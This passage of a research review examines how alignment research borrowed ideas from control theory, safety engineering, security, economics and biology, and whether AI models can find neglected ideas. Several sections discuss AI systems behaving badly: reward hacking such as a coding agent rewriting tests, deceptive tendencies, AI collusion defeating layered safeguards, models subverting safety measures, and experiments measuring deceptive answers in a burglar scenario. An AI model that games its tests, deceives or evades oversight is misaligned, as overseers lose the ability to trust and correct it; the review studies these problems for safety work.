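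The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they usually answered the combined question when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, both GPT-4o and much smaller models did no better than chance. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves a similar result for a simplified model.

This looks bad for anyone who hopes that broad reading will lead to connections on its own. However, Balesni and colleagues found that the models did combine facts without writing out intermediate steps when both facts appeared in the same training document, when both appeared in the prompt, or when the model had learned one of them in pretraining. For example, after the experimenters taught a model that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, it could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

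Later findings differ on how serious the problem is. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled single facts up to 97% of the time but scored about 1% on two-hop questions, such as when somebody's friend was born. The researchers then added combined facts about some of the people to the pretraining text, in nine formats. With the best format, the models correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about those people. They still scored only 1% or 2% on questions about people who had never appeared in a combined fact, whatever the format.

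If large models worked in the same way, they would not connect a concept from insurance law to other fields unless someone had already done so. But the largest model in these experiments had 774 million parameters, far fewer than current systems have, and real ideas appear in many more contexts than an invented person's birthday.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, traces models' failure to combine facts to later training. Shi taught models of seven to eight billion parameters a changed fact, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and asked who the head of state of that person's country was. After ordinary training on the changed facts, one model answered 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 54% when it used facts from its own pretraining. The model looks up the second fact in its middle layers, which still represented the old country. When Shi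 trained those layers to represent the new country as the model normally represents it, accuracy rose to 71%. This suggests that the model could already combine facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) and *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) also report changes to training that make models combine facts in controlled settings where they had failed.

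Newer models have improved even without special training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested them on real facts with questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Without writing out any steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Part of the gain came from letting Gemini process meaningless extra text, the numbers from 1 to 300, before it answered, which raised its two-hop score from 46% to 60%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

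All these tests come closer to measuring whether a model can combine given facts than whether it can notice which facts are relevant. The question about Russ's spouse specifies which two facts to join. In Swanson's case, the hard part was thinking of blood viscosity at all, and nobody had asked a question that mentioned it. Written reasoning almost completely fixes the problem of joining specified facts, because a model has little trouble joining two facts once it has written both down.

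Whether it fixes the second is less clear. A model produces each new word of its reasoning in one pass through its layers, so if it can't make a connection in a single pass, it has to wait until an intermediate idea gets written down some other way. Two-hop failures could therefore make noticing harder too, although the experiments don't test this inference. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing it in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* They found that models tend to guess when the prompt contains distracting premises along with the two relevant ones. A small model that they trained on such puzzles guessed for a long time and then abruptly reached 100% accuracy. Models can therefore learn to ignore distractions, but anyone looking for an idea to import from another field would have to ignore nearly everything ever published.

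### Famous papers

The references a model suggests for a paper show more directly which literature it draws on. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. They could match about 43% of the 274,951 suggested references to real publications. Of those matched, about 90% were among the top 10% most cited for their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

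The real works GPT-4o suggested were more cited than an equal number of the most cited works in each paper's own reference list. The researchers made this comparison because GPT-4o might also have suggested obscure papers but got their titles wrong. Its real suggestions were also about as close in subject to the paper as the paper's actual references were.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on natural language processing and had six models fill the gaps. When citing work in support, the models chose much more popular papers than the original authors had. The models also used fewer of their citation sentences to criticise or contrast, 11% to 17% compared with 19% for people. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search hardly changed its tone, so search tools and longer work don't automatically correct a model's citing habits, though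 this test measured criticism, not popularity. An agent that softens disagreements may also miss contradictions between fields, which Hanson wants models to look for.

The models did better than people on one measure, how often they cited themselves or a direct collaborator. Human authors did so 7% to 10% of the time, and the models at most 1.6%. If alignment writers are insular because they read their friends, as Hanson suggests, models are not insular for that reason.

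A preference for famous papers mostly makes a model less likely to notice relevant work, and it may do less harm when the model borrows ideas from other fields than when it does research within one. Inspection games are obscure to most alignment researchers but standard in their own literature, so a model that favours well-known work could still suggest them once its reasoning turned to economics. It is much less likely to suggest a neglected 1974 paper with twelve citations, and Swanson's method was most useful for connections that few people had read about.

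Models also make more errors with less familiar sources, which makes those sources harder to use. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and found that 74% were fabricated when the prompt asked for recent work, compared with 55% when it asked for seminal work. It also found that when at least three models cite the same work, the work is real 95.6% of the time. But a researcher who uses this agreement as a filter when searching for missed ideas will also discard any real source that only one model found.

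## What control theory, safety engineering and security offered

Whether models can find missing ideas matters only if alignment researchers have missed some. Hanson's charge of neglect was about biology, culture and economics, but missed ideas are easier to check for in the engineering disciplines, whose methods have exact definitions and publication dates. One can see roughly how long each method took to reach AI and who brought it there.

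### Feedback and barrier functions

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting, and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. This is called feedback, and control theory is the mathematics of designing feedback loops that work despite disturbances and delays.

Alignment researchers have used feedback for years, mostly without control engineers' vocabulary, so it is not an idea they missed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, describe this as a control loop. The language model is the "plant", meaning the system being controlled, and the reward model supplies the feedback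 signal. They add that researchers noticed in the 1980s that backpropagation, the main technique for training neural networks, is closely related to optimal control.

Control barrier functions are a better candidate. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, distinguish liveness, which means that something good eventually happens, from safety, which means that nothing bad ever does. To guarantee safety, an engineer describes the system by its state x, for example the position and speed of a car, and picks a function h that is zero or positive for acceptable states and negative for all others. The safe set is every x with h(x) ≥ 0. A system that starts in the safe set stays there if the controller always obeys the rule

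dh/dt ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh.) If some available action satisfies the rule in every state, h is a control barrier function. Far from the boundary, h is large and the rule permits almost anything. Near the boundary h may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

Suppose a cart on a track must not pass the 10-metre mark, and the controller sets its velocity u directly, so that x' = u. Take h = 10 − x and α = 1. Since h falls as fast as x rises, dh/dt = −u, and the rule becomes −u ≥ −(10 − x), or u ≤ 10 − x. The cart may move forward at up to 6 metres per second when x = 4 and up to 1 when x = 9, but it must not move forward when x = 10. If it always goes as fast as the rule allows, it gets ever closer to the mark without reaching it. If something pushes it to x = 12, the rule requires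 u ≤ −2, so the cart must move back towards the mark at 2 metres per second or faster.

An engineer can add this rule to any existing controller as a filter that changes a command only when it breaks the limit. At x = 4, the filter leaves a command to move at 3 metres per second unchanged, but at x = 9 it cuts the speed to 1 metre per second.

Control theorists were slow to use this themselves. Ames and colleagues trace the mathematics to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that you can tell whether a system will stay in a set by checking how it moves at the boundary. Others rediscovered his theorem around the 1970s, and researchers verifying hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching, seem to have rediscovered it again in the 2000s. Ames and colleagues think control theorists have given safety much less attention than liveness. If control theorists could lose track of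 their own theorem for decades, it would not be surprising if alignment researchers overlooked it too.

### What the state and h could be for a language model

For the cart, physics determines the state and how it changes, and the end of the track determines h. Researchers have not agreed on a state or an h for language models, as three recent papers show. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) studies AI agents that drive and shop in simulations. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal activations of existing language models. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

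| Attempt | State | What counts as time | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandya and colleagues | The outside world, which the agent knows through text | Steps in the task | Distance to failure, such as budget minus cart total |
| Tran and colleagues | Activations inside the model | One word-piece to the next | Score from a trained safety classifier |
| Singh and colleagues | The model's representation of every word-piece | Depth in the network | A threshold minus a toxicity score |

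The work of Pandya and colleagues is closest to the cart example. With a budget of $50, their h for shopping is 50 minus the total in the shopping cart, the same form as 10 − x. They used a related method in place of the barrier rule. It estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it does its best from now on. In shopping, a small model trained this way kept 7 of 8 carts within budget. The same model without this training kept 5, and GPT-4o with no special training kept 7. In driving, the trained model reached the goal safely 77% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-5 on its minimal thinking setting and 85% for a version that could see the true positions of everything.

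These are good results for a small model, but it still failed in 19% of drives, whereas a true barrier function rules failure out. The method also needs a fixed definition of safety and a simulator that reliably reports whether an outcome was safe.

In the other two attempts, h comes from a classifier, so any guarantee applies to the classifier's score. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee holds only if the learned barrier captures the intended property. To train the barrier, they gave every position in an answer the label of the whole answer, so the harmless opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe.

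Singh and colleagues are the most explicit about the limits. In their proof, the toxicity score stays a chosen distance below the threshold, which protects against small errors. If the margin is 0.20 and the classifier in the proof differs from the real one by at most 0.05, the real score is still at least 0.15 below the threshold. But the proof treats the network's separate layers as a continuous flow and leaves out the random sampling of words, and they state that it doesn't establish anything about a deployed model's behaviour. No one has a similar bound on the gap between a toxicity score and actual toxicity.

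Choosing h is even harder for alignment's central problems. A shop displays the cart total, but no instrument can measure how far a model is from deceiving its users. If a system behaves well only when it is being tested, the tests give the same results whether h is positive or negative. A barrier function is therefore useful only once somebody can measure the relevant property, and finding a way to do that is much of what alignment researchers are trying to do.

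This looks like late adoption, and people from the field where the ideas began did much of the work of bringing them over. Paulo Tabuada, for example, co-wrote both the 2019 account of barrier functions and the 2026 overview of deep learning. That overview treats safety and alignment as one of several recent, exploratory directions. It also describes an opportunity that nobody had yet taken, which is to apply control theory's techniques to selective state-space models. These models are an alternative to transformers and have almost the same form as the systems that control theorists study.

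### Leveson's account of accidents

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the idea of control to whole organisations. Investigators traditionally explain an accident as a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a mistake. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson wanted explanations that go beyond blame and include social and organisational causes. In her model, accidents come from "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints", as quoted in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016). On this view, the space shuttle Challenger was lost because nothing adequately controlled the release of hot gas from a joint, and the investigation has to cover the managers and procedures as well as the rubber seal.

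Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, set out the hazard analysis that Leveson built on this model and apply it to AI systems. Its main steps are:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, such as a command that somebody gives in the wrong situation, gives too late or never gives.
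4. Work out how each of these could happen, for example because feedback is missing or a controller has a mistaken picture of the process.

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, has done much to bring this work to AI. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes as an example a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway. Explained as a chain of events, the crash happened because neither the car nor the driver noticed the lorry. American investigators added that the design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, and that the system could not have identified a crossing lorry. In Leveson's terms, nothing enforced the constraints that the driver must stay engaged and that the car must drive itself only where its vision works.

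Dobbe's other main case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk classification system. He checks it against four conditions for control: a goal that includes safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and a model of how the process works. The Dutch system had the power to act, but it used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and took no account of what a false accusation does to a family. A more accurate classifier would have led to fewer false accusations, but the families still wrongly accused would have had no protection.

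Leveson's best-known lesson is that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) points out that a perfectly reliable face recognition system can help a government persecute people, while airlines fly safely with unreliable weather forecasts because pilots can respond to surprises.

### How far system safety has reached AI

Dobbe wrote in 2022 that AI researchers and policymakers had not yet absorbed these lessons. In 2025 he reviewed the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had written. The experts had clearly heard of system safety, since he found it in the chapter on reducing risks, but he did not find it in the executive summary or the recommendations. *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper from July 2026, still has "Unlearned Lessons from Sociotechnical Disasters" in its subtitle.

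Two groups have since applied Leveson's methods to the loss of human control over AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used the methods to list ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed an imaginary AI company that uses coding agents internally. They pieced the company together from real companies' published policies, regulations and research.

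The analysts found gaps that tests of a model would not reveal. The published rules named somebody who could widen the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who could narrow it and nobody to carry out catastrophic risk assessments. A careful reader might have spotted this without a formal method, but drawing every control loop forces an analyst to look for each missing part. Real companies may have people in these roles without saying so, and the analysts accept that others might have drawn different loops.

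Alignment researchers could reply that this concerns the organisation around a model, while their question is what the model is trying to do. Barrett and colleagues more or less agree, saying that their framework does not address alignment and that its use on systems with general human-level ability or beyond is an open question. Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, arguing that a model is not safe in itself, only in a particular setting. His argument shows that a safe model is not enough. But the model's aims still matter, because an organisation will find it much harder to enforce constraints on a system that works against them.

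System safety therefore counts as a late and partial import into alignment research. Few people brought it in. Dobbe helped write three of the works above, and Sean Fillingham helped write both studies of loss of control. They are more like the visiting outsiders in Shi and Evans's study than like an alignment researcher who reads widely.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In industries that require safety cases, the operator has to persuade a regulator, who would otherwise check the system against a list of rules.

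Alignment researchers have openly adopted the safety case. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a sketch of an alignment safety case based on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The approach is attractive because nobody yet knows which rules a regulator should set for advanced AI.

But engineers disagree about how well safety cases work. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft was lost in Afghanistan. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, who called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it missed the key dangers. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report found that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the loss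 because it had created a culture of "paper safety".

Leveson is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main objection is confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 message to a system safety mailing list, she argued that reviewers have the same bias as the people who write the cases. She has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson called this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins answered the critics in 2020. They dismissed some objections as resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accepted that the risk of confirmation bias deserves attention.

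A researcher who borrows both Leveson's accident model and the safety case from safety engineering also inherits a dispute between them. A model trained only on introductions to the subject may suggest safety cases without mentioning the Nimrod accident. This risk follows from Hanson's point about simple and expert versions of a field. The omission would matter because companies that want to release a product have a strong incentive to accept an argument that it is safe.

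### Do layered safeguards fail together?

Nuclear engineers install several safety barriers so that if one fails, the others can still hold. They call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind also appeals to it.

How much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is still 10%, so ten safeguards protect no better than one.

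Even a small chance of a shared failure makes the calculation badly wrong. If each of the ten safeguards has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats them all, then the chance that everything fails is about 1%, even if the safeguards otherwise fail independently. That is a hundred million times the chance if they were fully independent. Adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would barely lower it. A safeguard that still worked under the shared condition would help far more, even if it failed more often than the others.

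Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Training on human ratings failed under five of the conditions. These included deceptive tendencies that appear early in training, and extreme or sudden growth in ability, because people cannot rate work far beyond their own skill. Training on AI ratings and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model both failed under the same five, and also if AI systems collude. These three are the techniques that take few resources and fit easily into current practice. Dung and Mai thought debate would combine well with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, because the two shared only one clear weakness, dangerous generalisation from training.

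The authors based the comparison on their own judgement and call it exploratory. Some entries are doubtful. For instance, they list a technique called iterated amplification in their table as resistant to deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Nobody can yet put measured correlations into the calculation.

Even so, this may be the clearest example of a safety engineering idea that alignment researchers missed. Engineers have long studied common-cause failures, in which one event disables several protections at once. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work devoted to whether AI safety techniques share failures in this way, although companies were already relying on layers of them. Alignment researchers had adopted the principle of layered protection before they examined whether the layers fail independently, which is the condition that makes it work. In this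 case, people who work on alignment brought the idea over from engineering themselves.

### Security as a way of thinking

Safety engineers mostly worry about parts that wear out and people who make mistakes, while security engineers assume an opponent who looks for the weakest point and chooses when to attack. Passing most tests is therefore weaker evidence of security than of reliability. A bolt that holds in 999 tests out of 1,000 will probably hold tomorrow, but a lock that resists 999 burglars may fail every time against one who has learned how it works.

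In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for protecting information in computers, which security courses still teach. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. Fail-safe defaults means that the system should refuse access unless a rule grants it, and complete mediation means that it should check every request. Under economy of mechanism, protection should be simple enough that people can inspect all of it. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys where one person might misuse one. Least common mechanism means limiting the machinery that all users share and depend on. Psychological acceptability means that protection should be easy to use, because people will misuse or avoid it if it is awkward.

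The eighth principle, open design, says that protection should not depend on an opponent's ignorance of how it works. Researchers publish their tests and AI models learn from published text, so the principle raises the question of whether a test still measures anything once a model has been trained on the paper that describes it.

Threat modelling means writing down what a defender wants to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers know and can do, and which assumptions the defence relies on. Its main benefit is that people ask which attackers a system is safe against, and under what assumptions, instead of asking only whether it is safe.

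Alignment researchers did not miss this way of thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, urged them to adopt a "security mindset" in a 2017 dialogue. Arb Research's review describes a whole line of work, known as AI control, that starts by assuming that models are misaligned and trying to subvert safety measures. It also lists threat models among the tasks of a safety team at Google DeepMind, and an Anthropic paper on language models as "insider threats". (Despite its name, AI control owes more to security than to control theory, so a count of papers that use the word "control" would mislead in both directions.)

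Ideas from these fields that alignment researchers haven't used are harder to identify. Saltzer and Schroeder's economy of mechanism, the principle that a design should be small enough to inspect, may be one. But researchers who ignore it may be unable to follow it, because a neural network that monitors another has far too many parameters for anyone to inspect.

### Methods that did not fit

Sometimes researchers leave a method unused because they have examined it and found that it doesn't suit the problem. Saltzer and Schroeder, for example, considered two further principles from physical security and judged that they applied only imperfectly to computers. One was to compare the effort needed to break a protection with the attacker's resources. That works for a combination lock on a safe, where one can count the combinations, but nobody could estimate how long an attacker would need to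 find a mistake in a program.

Carlucci and colleagues give similar reasons for the methods they set aside, drawing on a 2023 review by Koessler and Schuett:

| Method | How it works | Why they set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | Trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it | They miss dangers from interactions between working parts, and assume a clear triggering event |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | List the ways in which each component can fail | It suits individual components better than risks that emerge from their interaction |
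| Hazard and operability studies | Examine a process section by section for departures from its intended design | They assume a well-defined process with a clear purpose, and no adversary |
| Quantitative risk models | Split a path to disaster into steps and give each a probability | Loss of control has no agreed steps and no catastrophic precedent, and tests of what models tend to do are immature |

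An AI system that proposed fault trees for loss of control would therefore be repeating an idea that specialists had already turned down. But Carlucci and colleagues rejected these methods on principle, without first trying them on their imaginary company. Better tests of what AI systems tend to do would also remove part of the case against quantitative models, and a fault tree might still be useful for a narrow question, such as how a particular shutdown system could fail.

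## What economics, biology and philosophy offered

Economics and biology are among the fields that Hanson accused writers on AI risk of neglecting. We can check his charge with the same questions we asked about engineering: what each field already had, when alignment researchers took it up, who brought it over and what is still unused. Philosophy is worth checking too, because several alignment problems are old questions about preference and choice. The dates are harder to pin down than for barrier functions, because researchers often used these ideas to discuss a problem for years before anyone built a method from them.

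### Rewarding the part one can measure

Alignment researchers have long quoted the economist Charles Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Fewer have used the model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991, which shows when this happens and what an employer can do about it.

Suppose a teacher divides her preparation time between practice for tests and lessons on solving unfamiliar problems. The school can measure test results but not problem-solving. She likes her work enough to do 10 hours a week for her basic salary. If she works more than that, for a total of T hours, she loses leisure worth (T − 10)²/2 pounds to her, however she divides the time. Her pupils need both kinds of teaching, so let their benefit be the product of the hours she spends on each.

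On a fixed salary she gains nothing by favouring either task, so she splits her time as the school asks, and the benefit is 5 × 5 = 25. Now the school offers a bonus worth £2 for each hour of test practice. Both tasks take the same effort per hour, but only test practice earns the bonus, so she drops problem-solving. She does 12 hours of test practice, the point at which the effort of one more hour would cost her £2. The benefit falls to 12 × 0 = 0. A bonus of one penny would do almost the same damage, since she would then spend 10.01 hours on test practice and none on problem-solving. The school therefore does best by paying no bonus.

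A bonus for test scores draws teachers away from problem-solving only if the two tasks compete for the same hours. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls tasks substitutes when effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements when it makes the other easier. If test practice made problem-solving easier to teach, the bonus could improve both.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied the multitask model to alignment. A designer may treat "get coffee" as one task when it is two, getting coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. A self-driving car's designer can easily reward a quick arrival, but it is hard to reward letting other drivers merge. If the reward for courtesy is unreliable, a strong reward for speed will outweigh it, so the designer may have to reward speed less than is technically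 possible. The multitask model thus adds a remedy to the warning in Goodhart's law.

The model fits many cases of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing the intended task. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game but not for finishing the race. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished.

But the comparison fails in several places. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, out of enjoyment or pride. A reinforcement learning system that starts from nothing and always receives the same reward learns nothing, so it has no equivalent of the fixed salary. A language model has a rough equivalent because it starts reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training. A weaker reward should disturb those habits less.

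AI models also don't tire. Writing honest code may take them no more effort than writing code that merely passes the tests, in which case the two goals need not compete. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its program passes is doing something worse than neglecting an unmeasured task, like a teacher who alters the answer sheets. To account for this, one would have to add cheating to the economic model as a separate task.

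Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out that employees arrive with their own interests, whereas a designer chooses what an AI system is rewarded for. They answer that once a system has learned from a flawed reward, its interests diverge from the designer's wherever the reward is wrong, and an economist's analysis then applies. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to reward hacking and stresses that the structure of the performance metric is unusually transparent in AI. This gives the AI developer an advantage over the school, because the developer can, for instance, run the scoring program on any answer and see what it rewards.

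The model was first used in alignment 27 years after it appeared, but hardly anyone worked on alignment for most of that time. Building something from the idea then took longer than one might expect. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2018 paper as mostly a conceptual framework, and formulates the relation between developer and AI model as an optimisation problem that a computer can solve to adjust the AI model's behaviour when it answers.

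### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper is mainly about the complete contingent contract, with only a small part on the multitask model. A complete contingent contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people can rarely write one. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover hurricanes or rotten peas.

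Some gaps in contracts arise because people can't think of everything, or because thinking and drafting take too much time and money. Others concern facts that no court could verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately and expect to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each in reward design. For example, a fact that no court can verify corresponds to a reward that no known technique can get a system to learn. They conclude that designers should expect their rewards to be wrong somewhere, and should study how to do well with an incomplete reward, much as economists study the best incomplete contract.

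Their most distinctive argument comes from law. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room and a vase is in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human porter whose contract covers only boxes will walk around the vase. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract, and she knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed.

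A general rule such as "change as little as possible" can't replace those terms. If the boxes hold medical equipment that patients need urgently, the vase doesn't matter, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution to alignment must draw on norms from outside the reward.

Developers have since achieved part of this differently, through pretraining. A language model learns from it that people mind broken vases, and can usually work out when they wouldn't. But the porter is careful because of penalties as well as knowledge. The argument now applies less to whether models know the norms than to whether they follow them when a reward favors breaking them.

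The paper also lists results that its authors thought might matter for AI systems that resist correction, and these seem to have attracted less follow-up. One is Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling, in which education reveals ability because able people can acquire it more easily. A system with the right goals likewise loses little when a person overrides its choice, so a willingness to ask for human input might reveal good goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield noted that a badly aligned system could send the same signal by asking only about choices where it already agrees with people.

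Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed in 1997 that a manager who knows enough to overrule an employee gives the employee less reason to investigate, so a manager can sometimes get more initiative by staying uninformed. People designing oversight for an automated alignment researcher might face the same conflict between initiative and supervision.

### Evolution as a model of training

Alignment writers took up one idea from biology very early. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet people use contraception and eat more sugar than is good for them. They act on desires that helped their ancestors reproduce, and few want to spread their genes as such. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made the point in 1992 by describing organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers, and Yudkowsky wrote about the phrase in 2007.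 In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues compared training to natural selection and argued that training might also produce a system with its own goals, which earn a high reward in training but lead to different results in new conditions.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objected in 2023 that the analogy compares the wrong processes. Selection acts on genomes, which shape how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding but hold far too little information to specify what a person will come to know and want. Training directly adjusts the weights that produce a model's behaviour, so it more closely resembles a person's learning within a lifetime. Developers can also inspect their models and correct them along the way. Other critics point out that there are more than eight billion people, which is a success so far in evolutionary terms.

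Human evolution shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. But it is a single case, so it is weak evidence about how often AI training will do the same.

Most of the people who brought this idea into alignment research were not biologists, and they changed it little. The usual analogy also leaves out some of biology's more exact tools. A breeder who selects cows only for milk yield tends to lower their fertility, because some of the same genes affect both. Quantitative geneticists can predict such side effects from the correlations between traits. Alignment researchers face a seemingly similar problem called emergent misalignment, which Arb Research describes as broad misbehaviour, such as deception or harmful advice, in a model that developers trained on one narrow antisocial task. It is unclear whether the geneticists' mathematics would help,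 since it works best when many genes each have a small effect.

A few people are working on other biological ideas. Roland Pihlakas has argued for building AI goals on homeostasis, the body's regulation of things like temperature and water, where both too little and too much do harm. Steven Byrnes studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts, hoping to give AI systems something similar. Arb Research estimated that Byrnes's line of work had one to five full-time people in 2025, compared with more than 500 who adjust models by the usual methods. The figures are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, but they suggest that biology is thinly staffed rather than ignored.

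### Self-other overlap

AE Studio, a technology company, deliberately looks for neglected ideas. Arb Research estimated that about 15 people worked on this programme. The programme's best-known product comes from neuroscience. Some researchers explain empathy by an overlap between the brain activity people use to represent themselves and the activity they use to represent others. Brain scans of people who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more of this overlap in a region involved in empathy, and scans of people with psychopathic traits show less.

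In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tested whether more self-other overlap would make a language model more honest. In their test story, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Only the model knows which room the object is in, and Bob asks it where to look. Naming the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

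To train the models, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whom they were about. In one, "you" plan to steal an object and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and you have to suggest a room to Bob. They ran both sentences through the model, measured the average squared difference between the two sets of activations at one layer, and adjusted the weights to reduce it. They never rewarded the model for an honest answer. Each trained version then answered 250 test questions with new rooms and objects.

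| Model | Deceptive answers before | When told to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

Scores on a general test of ability stayed level for the smallest model and fell by less than half a point out of ten for the others. Fifteen training runs took about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor, so a researcher can quickly test whether an idea of this kind has any effect.

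The reason deception fell is less clear. If you recommend a room to yourself, you name the one with the valuable object, so a model that treats Bob's question like its own will name that room too, even if it has not become more honest in general. In one sample answer after training, the model names the right room but adds that the plastic fork in the other room is a decoy to mislead others, which suggests some confusion about who is doing what. The researchers compared their method only with a request to be honest, not with ordinary training on honest answers, which might have worked just as well.

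Results on less similar stories were mixed. In a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% in the smallest. With Gemma, deception fell sharply, but the researchers' usual measure of overlap did not change. They then measured a different set of layers and found an increase, which is weaker support for the proposed mechanism than a change in the usual measure would have been.

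A second experiment used simulated agents that move around a plane. The researchers rewarded one kind for luring a partner to a false target and gave the other kind no reason to do so. Overlap separated the two kinds perfectly when measured over at least 500 episodes. But the researchers computed overlap by comparing an agent's activations when its partner was in view and when it was out of view. An agent that ignored its partner completely would get the highest possible score, so the measure may have picked up indifference to others, which is nearly the opposite of empathy.

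Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are simple, and propose testing the method on models that hide their intentions over long periods. They published a follow-up in 2025, but no independent group seems to have reported a test of the method. Their work shows that a loose analogy can lead to a working experiment, but not whether the neuroscience had anything to do with the result.

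### Preferences with gaps

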